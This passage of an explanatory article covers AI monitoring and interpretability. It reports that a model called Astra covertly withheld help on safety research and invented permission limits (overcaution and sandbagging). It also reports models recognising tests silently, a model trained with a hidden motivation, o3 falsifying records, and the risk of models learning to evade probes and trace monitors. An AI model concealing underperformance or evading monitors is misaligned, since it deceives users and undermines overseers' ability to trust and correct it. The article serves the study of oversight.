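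Extracts quoted by Zvi show the same pattern in OpenAI's everyday work. Astra's trace contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of employees' safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. Ethical doubt was far more common, appearing in 7.9% of safety and alignment requests and 2.9% of capabilities requests. OpenAI says 0.25% may be a lower bound, because most of the underperformance in the experiment occurred without such a decision. A model can express doubt and still do all the work, so the 7.9% is neither an upper bound nor an estimate of the true rate of withheld help.

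The most common explanation is excessive caution. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggests that Astra treats the tasks as questionable but avoids refusing them openly. Much safety research involves work that resembles misuse, such as training a model to evade a monitor or developing exploits. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks the tasks are close to what models learn to refuse, but not explicit enough to trigger a refusal. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon also sees discomfort with such tasks rather than a grand scheme to obstruct alignment research.

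The gap grew by 50% when the researchers added an instruction to be careful, which is the best experimental support for excessive caution as the explanation. Such an instruction should make an overly cautious model more cautious, but it wouldn't obviously affect a plan to obstruct safety research.

Training could have produced the pattern in several ways. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during Astra's reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training scored covertly reduced help higher than both an open refusal and a complete solution. That scoring would reward the behaviour even if the model had no motive for it. OpenAI hasn't established that this grader was the cause.

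It also found a supervised dataset that made models more likely to invent permission limits and to stop work on safety grounds. Subtracting the dataset's effect on the weights from the finished model closed the gap, but other experiments didn't show that the dataset alone was responsible.

The concealment is unacceptable whether caution, a faulty grader or something else caused it. As Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues, an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help.

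OpenAI also searched a large number of traces for signs that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its deployment or strategically obstructing safety research. It found none, but doesn't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. As the Bayes calculation shows, this search is weak evidence. Astra mostly underperformed without stating a decision to do so, so we can hardly expect its traces to state a motive. The evidence that Astra was too cautious comes more from the effect of the instruction to be careful than from the lack of worse motives in the traces. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI had warned in Astra's system card that it would probably fail to catch the model trying to underperform covertly.

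### Reading activations directly

A trace contains only what the model wrote, but a developer can also examine the activations behind it. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary model that has three neurons. A researcher runs the model on many texts about cats and averages its activations, getting, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). This average gives a direction for "cat". To score a new activation, the researcher multiplies it by this direction, number by number, and adds up the results:

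- (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.665, so it probably has to do with cats.
- (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so it probably doesn't.

In practice, researchers also use texts without cats, so that the probe doesn't respond to features that all texts share.

A probe takes little compute to run, but someone has to decide in advance what to look for and collect examples of it. This is difficult for states the model doesn't write about. If the examples of test recognition all come from traces that mention a test, the probe may learn to detect the mention and miss cases where the model recognizes a test without mentioning it. A high score shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

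To show that a model uses the information in its internal states, researchers have to intervene on those states. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" without writing "Texas", although internal components for Texas were active. When the researchers replaced these with components for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an unwritten intermediate step.

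Newer tools turn activations into sentences, so researchers don't have to choose a concept to look for beforehand. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short explanation of it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions, so the explanation has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

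Under this reward, the two copies could in principle communicate in a private code, as a model could under the information reward of Anwar and colleagues. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward explanations for being readable or faithful. They still found that the explanations became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main case studies with other methods.

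The tool has found signs of test recognition that do not appear in traces. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the tool's explanations indicated that the model recognised a test, though Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a set of standard programming problems and under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. According to The Decoder, the rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, while written recognition stayed near zero in most of them.

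The low rate in real conversations is evidence against the tool having generated suspicions at random, since it would then have produced them there too. But test prompts also differ from ordinary conversations, and the explanations might reflect that a prompt looks artificial even if this doesn't affect what the model does.

Anthropic also tested whether the tool could help an auditor uncover a hidden motivation. It had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single concealed motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. With the tool but no access to the training data, the auditor identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even when it had other ways of reading activations.

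The explanations can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check a false statement about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other means. The tool generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, so running it on every token of a long trace would take too much compute.

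In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it was shifting its work towards practical uses such as monitoring, partly because it expects reading reasoning traces to become less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

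### When traces and activations agree or conflict

Even an imperfect tool for reading activations can add a lot of information to a clean trace. The model that cheats in 20% of runs leaves 36.4% of its cheats out of the trace, so a run with a clean trace has an 8.3% chance of involving cheating. Suppose the tool flags 60% of these silent cheats and 1% of honest runs (both rates are invented). For a run with a clean trace, the chance of cheating then rises to about 85% if the tool flags it and falls to about 3.5% if it doesn't.

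The result depends on how well the tool detects cheats that the model doesn't write about. A developer who tested it only on cheats that the model did write about might overestimate its accuracy on the others, since the activations could differ between the two cases. Clean results from both the trace and the tool are better evidence than either alone, but only if the two don't tend to miss the same cheats.

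Agreement can also be misleading because, once the model has written "this looks like a test", its later activations will contain information about tests. A tool that detects this information may only be detecting the written sentence. Agreement is stronger evidence if the tool finds the same information in activations from before the model wrote the sentence, and stronger still if changing those activations changes what the model does.

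If the tool finds something in the activations that isn't in the trace, the model may have left it out, or the finding may be a false positive. Comparing ordinary runs, as Anthropic did with real conversations, helps show how often false positives occur. If the trace contains something the tool can't find, the tool may have missed it, or the words may be a habit left over from training that has no connection to what the model does next. Editing the words out of the trace would help distinguish these two cases.

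Korbak and colleagues propose a more detailed comparison, which checks whether tools that examine activations also pick out the words a trace monitor treats as important. If they don't, the monitor may be relying on text that has little effect on the model.

One of OpenAI's results for o3 shows where such a comparison would be useful. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify records, the model discussed graders or oversight in its traces in 54.9% of runs near the end of its capabilities training, but in only 2.7% in the released version. Falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or still responds to signs of oversight without writing about them.

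Suppose a tool reliably detected this reasoning in the earlier version, where the traces could confirm it. If the tool found it about as often in the released version, the model probably still took oversight into account but had stopped writing about it. If the tool found it much less often, it would be more likely that the model had stopped taking oversight into account, although training might also have altered the activations so that the tool could no longer detect the reasoning.

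OpenAI is already testing possible detection methods using the reasoning that its models still write down. It also warns that training a model against a probe could teach the model to evade it, as can happen with a trace monitor.
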